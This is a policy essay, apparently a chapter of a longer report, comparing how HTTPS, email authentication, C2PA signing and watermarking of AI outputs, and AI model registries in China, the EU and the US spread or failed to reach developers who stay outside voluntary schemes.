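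Meanwhile, browser makers and others made staying with HTTP less attractive. Felt, Barnes and colleagues list several measures in place by early 2017 in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. Browsers restricted certain features to HTTPS pages. Chrome and Firefox warned people against typing passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages, Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher, and the White House budget office required HTTPS for federal websites. Chrome later marked all HTTP pages "Not secure".

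Browser makers also tightened their control of the authorities. In 2011 a trusted authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Google and others responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can remove them. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to list the certificate, and the browser checks for these timestamps when it connects to the site. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

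An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but a browser that requires timestamps will reject it, so nobody needs to find every hidden certificate. This solves the completeness problem, which opt-in schemes for AI have not solved, but only because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. A developer can use a hidden AI model on its own computers without anyone else's acceptance.

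Chrome introduced the logging requirement in stages. Google announced it for the most expensive class of certificates in September 2013, and most authorities waited until the month before the January 2015 deadline to comply. Chrome extended it in 2016 to Symantec, an authority that had issued certificates improperly, and in July 2018 to every certificate issued after April of that year. By early September 2018, 99.5% of the connections subject to the requirement complied. Stark and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of authorities, each of which could do the work for all its customers. Another security measure, HTTP Public Key Pinning, required every site owner to act separately. Few did, and Chrome decided to drop it.

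### Chrome's warnings before insecure sites

HTTPS reached about 95–99% of Chrome page loads around 2020 and then levelled off. In 2022, Chrome introduced an opt-in setting that asks users for permission before opening an HTTP site. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced that the setting would become the default for public sites a year later, with Chrome 154.

Google had good reason to wait. In 2015 such a warning would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. When Chrome began requiring certificates to be logged, users clicked through about half of the resulting warnings, and some switched to another browser. Stark and colleagues call this a "first-mover risk", since the first browser to impose a rule may lose users to its competitors. By 2025 only about one page load in fifty used HTTP, so a warning would be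 much less risky for Google.

Waiting longer would probably not have helped, because HTTPS use had stopped growing and attackers need only one insecure page load. The "Not secure" label didn't solve this either. According to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026), many users overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has connected and exposed their data. Some sites redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS too quickly for the label to appear.

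Google limited the number of warnings. Once a user has approved a site, Chrome doesn't warn them about it again unless they stay away for at least two weeks. Chrome also exempts private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router. Many routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no authority can certify a single owner, and the exemption avoids penalising these sites for lacking a certificate they can't get. Excluding private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

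Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them could have switched without much difficulty but had never got round to it. Meanwhile, Google tried the new default on a small share of users. Half of them saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. In 2026 Google turned the setting on first for people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection, more than a billion users by its own count.

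The change shipped slightly ahead of schedule. Google released version 154 on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default (窓の杜 2026, *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*). On 21 October, DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that the change had reached all users. According to Google's figures, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more (Pogorelec 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Phone users see even fewer. The figures don't cover how often users click through the warnings or how many of the remaining sites have switched to HTTPS. Users can still turn the warnings off (Oberoi 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

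Site owners now depend heavily on decisions like these. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that rely on those keys have a little over three months from the announcement to replace their certificates before Chrome starts showing visitors a full-page warning.

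### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

Digital signatures did eventually become widespread in email, but mail servers create them, not the people who write the messages. Under the DKIM standard, the sending server signs each outgoing message, and the domain's owner publishes the public key in the domain name system. Two related standards, SPF and DMARC, let the owner list the servers that may send mail for the domain and tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Receivers can then verify that a bank's server sent a message, but not which employee wrote it.

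These standards were voluntary too, and studies from 2015 to 2018 found that many organisations had not adopted them. Few receiving servers rejected messages with invalid DKIM signatures, so senders had little to lose. In 2024, Gmail and Yahoo gave them more to lose. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below a set level. These rules took effect in February 2024. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail increased enforcement from November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections for senders who don't comply.

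Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, and said 50% more bulk senders had started following good security practice. The figures appear in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication and so has an interest in the rules' success. Some of the fall may also come from spammers giving up on Gmail rather than senders starting to authenticate. Even so, the change was large and quick compared with 27 years of PGP and S/MIME at the university. PGP needed millions of people to change their habits, whereas Gmail and Yahoo could pressure a much smaller number of companies that needed to reach their users.

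### Ease, cost, network effects and gatekeepers

Ease of use clearly helped HTTPS, since Let's Encrypt saved administrators hours of work and visitors had to do nothing. But Docker Hub's signing tool was also convenient, and developers signed only 1% of what they uploaded. Ease of use seems to matter most once people have another reason to opt in.

*Cost* is a similarly limited explanation. PGP was free from the beginning and still stalled. The certificate authority StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, though it charged for cancelling them. Four years later, most page loads still used HTTP. Let's Encrypt combined free certificates with automation, and each made the other more useful. A hosting company can't easily automate a million certificates if it has to pay for each one.

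*Network effects* arise when a tool becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If 5% of people can read encrypted email and people choose their correspondents at random, only 0.25% of pairs (5% × 5%) can use it. A website that adopts HTTPS benefits at once, because its visitors' browsers already support it. At the university, signed emails were over 40 times as common as encrypted ones, which fits this explanation because the recipient of a signed email doesn't need special software. But network effects can't explain why S/MIME users who could encrypt messages to each other rarely did.

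The evidence is strongest for *gatekeepers*. Maven Central, Chrome and Gmail each set a condition for reaching a large number of people, and most of those affected met it. It is less clear how much browser makers contributed to the rise in HTTPS before 2020, because free certificates, browser warnings and a search-ranking boost for HTTPS sites all arrived within a few years of each other, and HTTPS was already spreading. Felt and colleagues cite a study that found the number of leading websites with certificates grew by 23% between 2012 and 2013.

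Gatekeepers also relied on the other three. Chrome could warn about HTTP sites in 2026 because almost every public site could get a free certificate and almost all had one. A cloud provider that refused to host AI models without an independent safety test would be in a weaker position. Testing a model costs far more than getting a certificate, and if most models lacked a test, customers could move to a less demanding provider, as some Chrome users switched browsers when they saw too many warnings.

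### What a certificate never covered

HTTPS prevents anyone between the browser and the website from reading or altering what passes through, and confirms that the browser has reached the domain it requested. But the domain may belong to a criminal. Someone who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it, because they do control that domain. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS, according to some measures.

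For a higher price, certificate authorities had also checked an applicant's business registration or legal identity, as well as its control of a domain, and browsers displayed the results. Researchers found that users didn't notice or understand the difference, and the main browsers stopped showing it or announced plans to stop. Users could also misread any sign of approval for HTTPS as approval of the site's content, which is one reason browsers moved towards warning about HTTP instead.

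For a time, Let's Encrypt checked whether Google had listed a site as dangerous before issuing it a certificate, but it later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities are badly placed to judge a site's content, which can change completely the day after they issue a certificate. Their only penalty, withdrawing the certificate, is also too broad because it affects the whole domain. A major news site could lose its certificate over one infected advertisement. Browsers see a page's content when the user opens it and can warn the user about that page alone.

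A TLS certificate is almost no evidence that a site is honest, since dishonest sites can get one just as easily. HTTPS could become nearly universal partly because every site owner can prove control of their own domain. But a developer can't honestly prove that a dangerous AI model is safe, so a useful safety certificate would have to turn some developers away. It could cover 95–99% of them only if nearly all of them had safe models.

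## Signed AI outputs and the content nobody signed

Developers of image, video and text generators can mark their systems' output so that anyone can find out that an AI model made it. They can attach signed metadata, a record stored with the file, or add a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the content itself. Either works well for developers who take part, as long as the mark survives. An unmarked picture is harder to interpret because it may be a real photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't add marks, or an AI picture that lost its mark.

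### How signed metadata works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The standard's basic unit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is the *manifest*, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

Suppose an image generator draws a flooded street. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the image and writes a manifest that contains the fingerprint and states that an AI model made the image. The software signs the manifest with the developer's private key and stores it with the image. If someone brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program can add a signed record of the change. A newspaper that receives the file verifies the signature and compares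 the fingerprint with the image. It also looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

A successful check shows who made the statements attached to a file and that the file is unaltered, but the statements could still be false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. For example, a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid signature when someone posts it as today's news. C2PA (2025) describes its own system as "not a cure-all for misinformation".

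People often lose a manifest without meaning to. A screenshot creates a new file with the picture but not the manifest, and most platforms drop the manifest when they process an upload. The picture looks the same afterwards, so viewers can't tell that it ever had a manifest.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the pixels, sound or words, so it can survive a change of file. In a simplified scheme, a secret key picks out 10,000 pairs of pixels, and the generator makes the first pixel in each pair slightly brighter. In an unmarked image, the first pixel would be the brighter one in about 5,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 50. If a detector with the key counts 5,300, that is six standard deviations above 5,000, and chance would produce a count that high in about one unmarked image in a billion.

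Modern systems use neural networks to embed subtler patterns. Some add the pattern while the model generates the image, so every output carries it (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*).

Editing weakens the evidence. If someone crops the image and leaves only 5,000 of the pairs, the detector might count 2,650 when the average for an unmarked image is 2,500. A count that high would occur by chance in about one unmarked image in 90,000. Heavy compression can push the count closer to half, until the detector can't distinguish the watermark from chance. Even a strong watermark shows only that a particular generator probably made the content, and usually doesn't provide any information about who edited it.

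Users also need the right detector. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them. Fact-checkers must upload an image to each company's detector, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Some developers combine manifests with watermarks. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI adds both C2PA manifests and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to supported outputs.

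### What a missing mark tells a viewer

Suppose a social media feed contains 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-made and 700 real. Generators that mark their output made 200 of the AI images, and 95% of their marks survive, so 190 images have a mark. The other 810 consist of 700 real photographs, 10 AI images that lost their marks, and 100 AI images from generators that never added any. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is:

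110 / 810 = 14%

Before checking for a mark, a viewer of this feed would put the chance that an image is AI-generated at 30%. If the mark is missing, the chance falls to one in seven, which is some evidence that the image is real but not proof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as "silent when absent", which is roughly true when few generators add one, but not in this feed.

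Most of the remaining error comes from generators outside the scheme. If every mark survived, 100 of the 800 unmarked images would still be AI-made, or 12.5%. If half of the 100 images from non-marking generators came from participants instead, the share would fall to 8%, even if 5% of marks were still lost.

People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. Suppose that 40 of the 300 AI images are deceptive and that all 40 come from such generators. Setting aside the 190 marked images removes none of these 40, so deceptive images go from 4% of all the images to 5% of those left. A viewer would be wrong to feel safer with the unmarked images.

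### How often platforms keep and show the marks

A 95% survival rate is generous for social media. In three audits between October 2025 and September 2026, testers posted AI-made files on large platforms and checked whether a label appeared. In the first, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items. Its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding C2PA manifests to images from its generator at meta.ai.

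Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten generators in September. They made 17 images and videos, 15 of which had machine-readable marks, and uploaded them 59 times. Platforms labelled 36 of the uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini got a label, compared with one of seven from the Chinese generator Kling AI, although the Kling files contained metadata about their AI origin.

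Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks, though OpenAI's and Google's detection tools could still read their own companies' marks. A person who downloads one of these pictures and posts it elsewhere may therefore unknowingly share an unmarked file.

The auditors did not try to hide where their files came from, so their results are weak evidence about deceptive posts. To study those, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood" and "war" and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 deepfakes (realistic fabricated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine), and only 14 had a platform label. The sample is small, and it probably misses the most convincing deepfakes because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication.

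If platforms labelled only 61% of the 200 images from marking generators in the earlier example, 122 would have a label. The other 878 would include 178 AI-made images, so an unlabelled image would have a 20% chance of being AI-made instead of 14%.

### Whether labels make unlabelled images more believable

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union news posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-made images. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "AI-Generated" on most or all of the AI images. Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people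 who saw no labels, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Many participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, asked 877 Instagram users in Germany whether the events in twelve images had really happened. Six of the images were AI-made, and some groups saw labels on three of those six. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

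Some of that increase is reasonable, because labelling three of the AI images reduced the share of AI images among the unlabelled ones from 6 in 12 to 3 in 9. Perceived authenticity rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that labels make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

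Larger experiments disagree about the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested 11,044 people and found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no total effect on unlabelled AI images, apparently because the labels also made viewers more suspicious in general, which offset the impression that people had made the unlabelled images. The effect is probably small and depends on the setting, though even a small one could matter on platforms where most deepfakes have no label.

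Labels also put honest users at a disadvantage. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts got less engagement, so a creator who discloses using AI may lose part of their audience to one who doesn't.

### Signing real photographs instead

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should focus on "fingerprinting real media", according to *Dream machine* (2026). Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025. YouTube shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose C2PA metadata confirms it.

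Suppose no AI images are marked, but cameras have signed 140 of the 700 real photographs in the feed. Of the 860 unsigned images, 300 are AI-made, or 35%. This is barely above the 30% that a viewer would have assumed without any signatures. The table shows how the result changes as more photographers sign.

| Real photographs signed | Unsigned images | AI-made share of unsigned images | Real photographs without a signature |
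|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 700 | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |
| 140 of 700 | 860 | 35% | 560 |
| 350 of 700 | 650 | 46% | 350 |
| 630 of 700 | 370 | 81% | 70 |
| 693 of 700 | 307 | 98% | 7 |

A missing signature is strong evidence that a photograph is fake only when nearly all real photographs have one. For a similar reason, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening public HTTP sites only after HTTPS had reached about 95–99% of page loads. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that signed metadata discourages people from removing it only if its absence looks suspicious, which would require real content to be signed too and platforms to preserve the signatures. At present, a photographer who signs a picture may lose the signature by uploading it.

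In the row with 630 signed photographs, a viewer who distrusts every unsigned image is right in 300 cases and wrong in 70. Those 70 might come from people with older phones, from archives that predate signing cameras, or from a witness to police violence who doesn't want to attach identifying information. These people have done nothing wrong, and some have the most to lose if nobody believes their pictures.

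News organisations can also suffer. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. That belief lowered demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was genuine.

### Rules for unmarked content in China and the European Union

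China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Pawelczyk and colleagues report penalties for removing a label and for falsely marking human-made content as AI-generated. Platforms must also check uploads. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata has no such label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither a hidden label nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI generation, it must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content.

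This last rule applies to developers who never marked their output, but it relies on detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 110 unmarked AI images in the earlier feed and wrongly flags 5% of the 700 real photographs. It would flag 88 AI images and 35 real photographs, so 28% of the flagged images would be real.

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on providers of AI systems. Article 50 requires them to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, and requires businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that fail to mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

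A voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 explains how to comply. It generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Signatories must also give the public a way to check content, usually for free. They must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that users no longer need to try each one.

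The European Commission's list of 18 November has 266 signatories, 103 of which signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused the EU's code for general-purpose models. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list. But companies that haven't signed can still mark their output. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, a public tool could verify the C2PA data in files from xAI's Grok, Adobe and ByteDance's CapCut. Files from Meta AI had only simpler metadata.

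Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* confirms that staying out is not a violation in itself, but these companies must show by other means that they comply. They may have to compare their own measures with the code's, and they may receive more requests for information. National authorities assess each case individually. The American testing framework has no such underlying duty for developers who decline to take part.

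Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Common technical standards for marking and detection were still being prepared on 2 December.

European rules are less specific than China's about what a platform should do with an unmarked file. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't require any particular method. The marking code makes *forensic detection*, which looks for signs of AI generation in unmarked content, optional for providers. Slaughter and May explain that the drafters didn't consider it mature enough to require.

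### Why open-weight generators are the hardest case

When someone makes a picture with ChatGPT, OpenAI can add its marks before the user receives the file. An open-weight generator can run on the user's own computer, where the developer has no such control. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that attribution schemes need generator operators to cooperate, and fail when people run open-source tools locally.

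Signed metadata also depends on keeping a key secret. If a developer published its private key with the model, anyone could sign any file in the developer's name, so a signature wouldn't show who made the file. If the developer keeps the key secret, people who run their own copies of the model can't sign as the developer. They could use their own keys, but only those who wanted to disclose their use of AI would. A developer can build a watermark into the model, but users can alter an open-weight model, so the developer can't guarantee that every copy still adds the watermark.

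EU law also leaves gaps. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EU's final guidelines keep open-source AI systems under Article 50 but treat components, such as a model on its own, separately. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model and sells it in the EU must mark the app's output. The code only encourages the model's developer to include marking, although an early draft would have required it of developers who signed. Someone who runs the model at home for private purposes has no duty under the Act to disclose a deepfake.

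Persuading the developer to join later would help only with new versions, because people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded. Platforms can't simply refuse unmarked files either, because in the first example this would block all 700 real photographs along with 110 AI images.

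## Model registries and unregistered models

Model registries seem better than marks on content for dealing with developers who stay out, because a ban on unmarked pictures would also catch real photographs, while a ban on unregistered AI models would not. But a registry affects those developers only if somebody checks it and refuses unlisted models.

### What a registry entry holds

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries that developers of the most capable models would have to join before releasing a model to the public. Each entry would identify the developer and describe what the model does. It would also give the model's size, training compute, the amount and sources of training data, safety test results, and the security measures protecting its weights. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They could group related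 versions into a family and keep full details only for the most capable ones.

Anyone could search a small public part of the registry, where each registered model would have its own identifying number. The government would keep most of the rest confidential, since training methods are trade secrets and could help someone build a dangerous model. A hospital could find out whether its supplier's model was registered, but probably not how the model did in the tests. Like the American testing framework, the registry would not cover models that companies use only internally.

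### Why a fingerprint identifies only exact copies

A registry can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, a short number that a program computes from the file. Suppose a tiny model has four weights: 12, 50, 33 and 8. A toy fingerprint multiplies each weight by its position, adds the results and keeps the last two digits:

(1 × 12) + (2 × 50) + (3 × 33) + (4 × 8) = 243, which gives 43

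Anyone who computes the fingerprint from an exact copy of the model also gets 43. If someone trains the model a little further and the third weight moves from 33 to 34, the sum becomes 246 and the fingerprint 46. The model may behave almost exactly as before, but its fingerprint no longer matches its registry entry.

Real fingerprints are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so a slightly retrained copy's fingerprint is no closer to the original's than an unrelated model's would be. Compressing a model to run on a laptop has the same effect. To recognise a modified copy, an inspector has to compare the weights themselves or the two models' answers to the same questions.

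Fingerprints work better for lists of accepted models than for lists of banned ones. Changing one weight changes a model's fingerprint, so anyone can get a banned model past a website's filter that way. A website that accepts only registered fingerprints would refuse the altered model. But then everyone who adapts an open-weight model for an honest purpose has to register the new version, or the website has to take their word that it belongs to a registered family.

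Developers can already sign their models' fingerprints voluntarily. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that computes a fingerprint for each file in a model and signs the whole list with the developer's key. Signing protects a developer's customers from tampered copies, but an unsigned model runs just as well, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found almost no signed models on Hugging Face.

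### China's compulsory filing system

China requires registration for many AI services. 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the requirement covers public-facing generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the country's internet regulator.

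By 31 October 2026 the regulator had listed 1,245 services, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only call a listed model register with a local office instead, and 955 had done so. Every app must display the name and number of the model it uses. Foreign companies also file, and Apple Intelligence was one of seven services running on phones that completed the process in July, according to 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

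Article 13 of China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, requires app stores to check a provider's security assessment and filing. If the provider has broken the rules, the store must act, for example by refusing or removing the app. The English text is in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Rules for AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026 repeat this requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

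In July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licence. But the checks seem to have had gaps. Huawei added a specific review of AI filings to its app store only during a government campaign that began in April 2026, more than three years after the duty took effect. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the campaign's first phase. The campaign targeted unfiled models along with other problems, including missing AI labels and poisoned training data, so the total doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

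A Chinese filing is also limited evidence that a model is safe. McKernon and colleagues describe the register as mainly a way to manage AI's influence on public opinion, so a listed model could still help someone make a biological weapon.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The European Union's database covers uses of AI rather than models. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to register it, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside it won't have to register the model there. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services among the other fields covered.

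Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Registration depends on the same high-risk category, so in practice it should start then too.

Some systems in these fields are exempt from the main duties because their providers have judged them not to be high-risk. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring registration for these systems, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. Providers must still register them, though they can submit less information than before. Keeping the requirement makes the database more useful for finding outsiders. If exempt providers could stay off the list, an official who noticed that a hiring tool was missing from it couldn't tell whether the provider had claimed the exemption or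 ignored the law.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it. A private employer has no such duty, so an unregistered provider could lose its government customers but keep its other customers until a regulator noticed.

### A phone register with a duty to refuse

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, argued that compulsory registration helps even though the developers who comply will mostly be harmless, because it can reveal those who evade it. But this works only for developers investigators already know about. A duty to refuse unlisted developers doesn't require finding them first, just as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates without having to search for them.

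American phone companies have had such a duty since September 2021. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, keeps a *Robocall Mitigation Database* of phone providers that have certified what they do to stop illegal automated calls. Other phone companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that isn't in it. An unlisted provider can reach American phones only by sending its calls through a listed one, so almost any provider has to join to stay in business.

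The database did not end illegal robocalls, though there might have been more without it. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders.

Bad actors could list themselves in the FCC's registry because the FCC accepted filings without examining each one first. In October 2023 it began proceedings against 20 providers. Some had uploaded blank pages instead of their plans, and one had submitted a Windows printer test page. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers with deficient filings, which required other companies to stop taking their calls.

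Refusing calls worked better when the FCC knew whom to block. In July 2022 it ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from a network that sold fake car warranties, and it later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. Phone companies could shut out a provider once they had its name, but they could not tell from the database alone which listed providers were dishonest.

### Who could refuse an unregistered model

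McKernon and colleagues want a similar duty for AI. Businesses that use or sell access to a model powerful enough to need registration would have to verify that it was registered, or pay a fine. They compare this to banks checking their customers' identities and pharmacies checking that a doctor is licensed. The duty would work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

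Such duties may suit countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that duties in these places fall mostly on buyers, platforms and businesses that use AI, rather than on the companies that build the models.

The possible gatekeepers differ in what they can see and block.

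| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can block | How an outsider could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app, its developer and any filing number | Installation from that store | Offer the model on a website |
| Cloud provider | The customer and the computers it rents | Use of those computers | Use another provider or its own chips |
| Model-hosting site | The weight files and the account that uploaded them | Downloads from that site | Use another site or share files directly |
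| Public buyer | Whatever its contracts require suppliers to disclose | Its own purchases | Sell to private customers |
| Payment firm | The seller and the payments, but not the model | Payments through its network | Give the model away or take other payments |

*App stores* can easily check a filing number, but many apps send users' questions to a model on a remote server, so an app could display a registered model's number and use a different model. Stores also miss more obvious violations. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that a watchdog found 102 apps in Apple's and Google's stores on 21 January 2026 that could remove clothes from people's photographs.

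App stores outside China may also have more freedom to keep an app that a regulator objects to. When a German regulator reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google over data protection, EU law required the two companies to assess the complaint but not to remove the app immediately. Neither had announced a block when AI CERTs described the case.

Model-hosting sites are best placed to use fingerprints because they hold the weights. They could check every upload against the register before anyone downloads it. Cloud providers often can't see which model a customer runs. They could ask customers and make a false answer a breach of contract, but their records of customers and chips are more useful for finding undeclared compute.

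*Public buyers* have the simplest task, since they can demand proof of registration before signing a contract. *Payment firms* know the least about models but can put pressure on those who know more. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image-generation models, lost card payments because its processor objected to explicit content. It had already tightened its rules to try to keep the processor, and it stayed online afterwards. Payment firms could similarly press hosting sites to refuse unregistered models, but they would have little effect on a developer who gives a model away.

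### An open-weight model on private machines

Suppose a developer publishes an unregistered open-weight model, and 10,000 people download it before the hosting site takes it down. Of these, 300 build it into products and 9,700 run it on their own computers. App stores, cloud providers and business customers can still refuse many of the 300 products, but no intermediary can stop the other 9,700 people from using their copies. Someone who wants the model for an attack has no reason to release a product, so that person is probably among the 9,700.

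To prevent this, a hosting site would have to check the register before the first download, and the developer could still bypass the site. In December 2023, Mistral AI released its Mixtral model by posting a link that let people copy the files directly from each other's computers.

The Chinese system has a similar limit. Its filing duty applies to services offered to the public, so it doesn't cover a person who downloads a model and uses it alone. The three phone-based services that joined the list in September and October 2026 run on users' own devices, but a company offers each of them to the public and can file for all its users.

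### Small developers and central control

Registration may cost a small developer more than it can afford, especially if customers must refuse unlisted models. China's experience suggests that even large companies withdraw products when rules are expensive or unclear. On the day the companion rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen stopped letting users build their own AI agents. *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题* (宋 and 温, 2026) reports that Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed compliance costs and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. He was discussing the rules as a whole, which include age checks and emergency help for users, so his explanation is only weak evidence about the cost of filing.

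McKernon and colleagues reply that a registry can ask mostly for information developers already have, and can exempt all but the most capable models. The exemption would spare most start-ups, but it would also leave out some small models that are dangerous because of their specialised training. McKernon and colleagues therefore suggest extra caution about models for high-risk fields such as biotechnology. Some small developers would then have to register.

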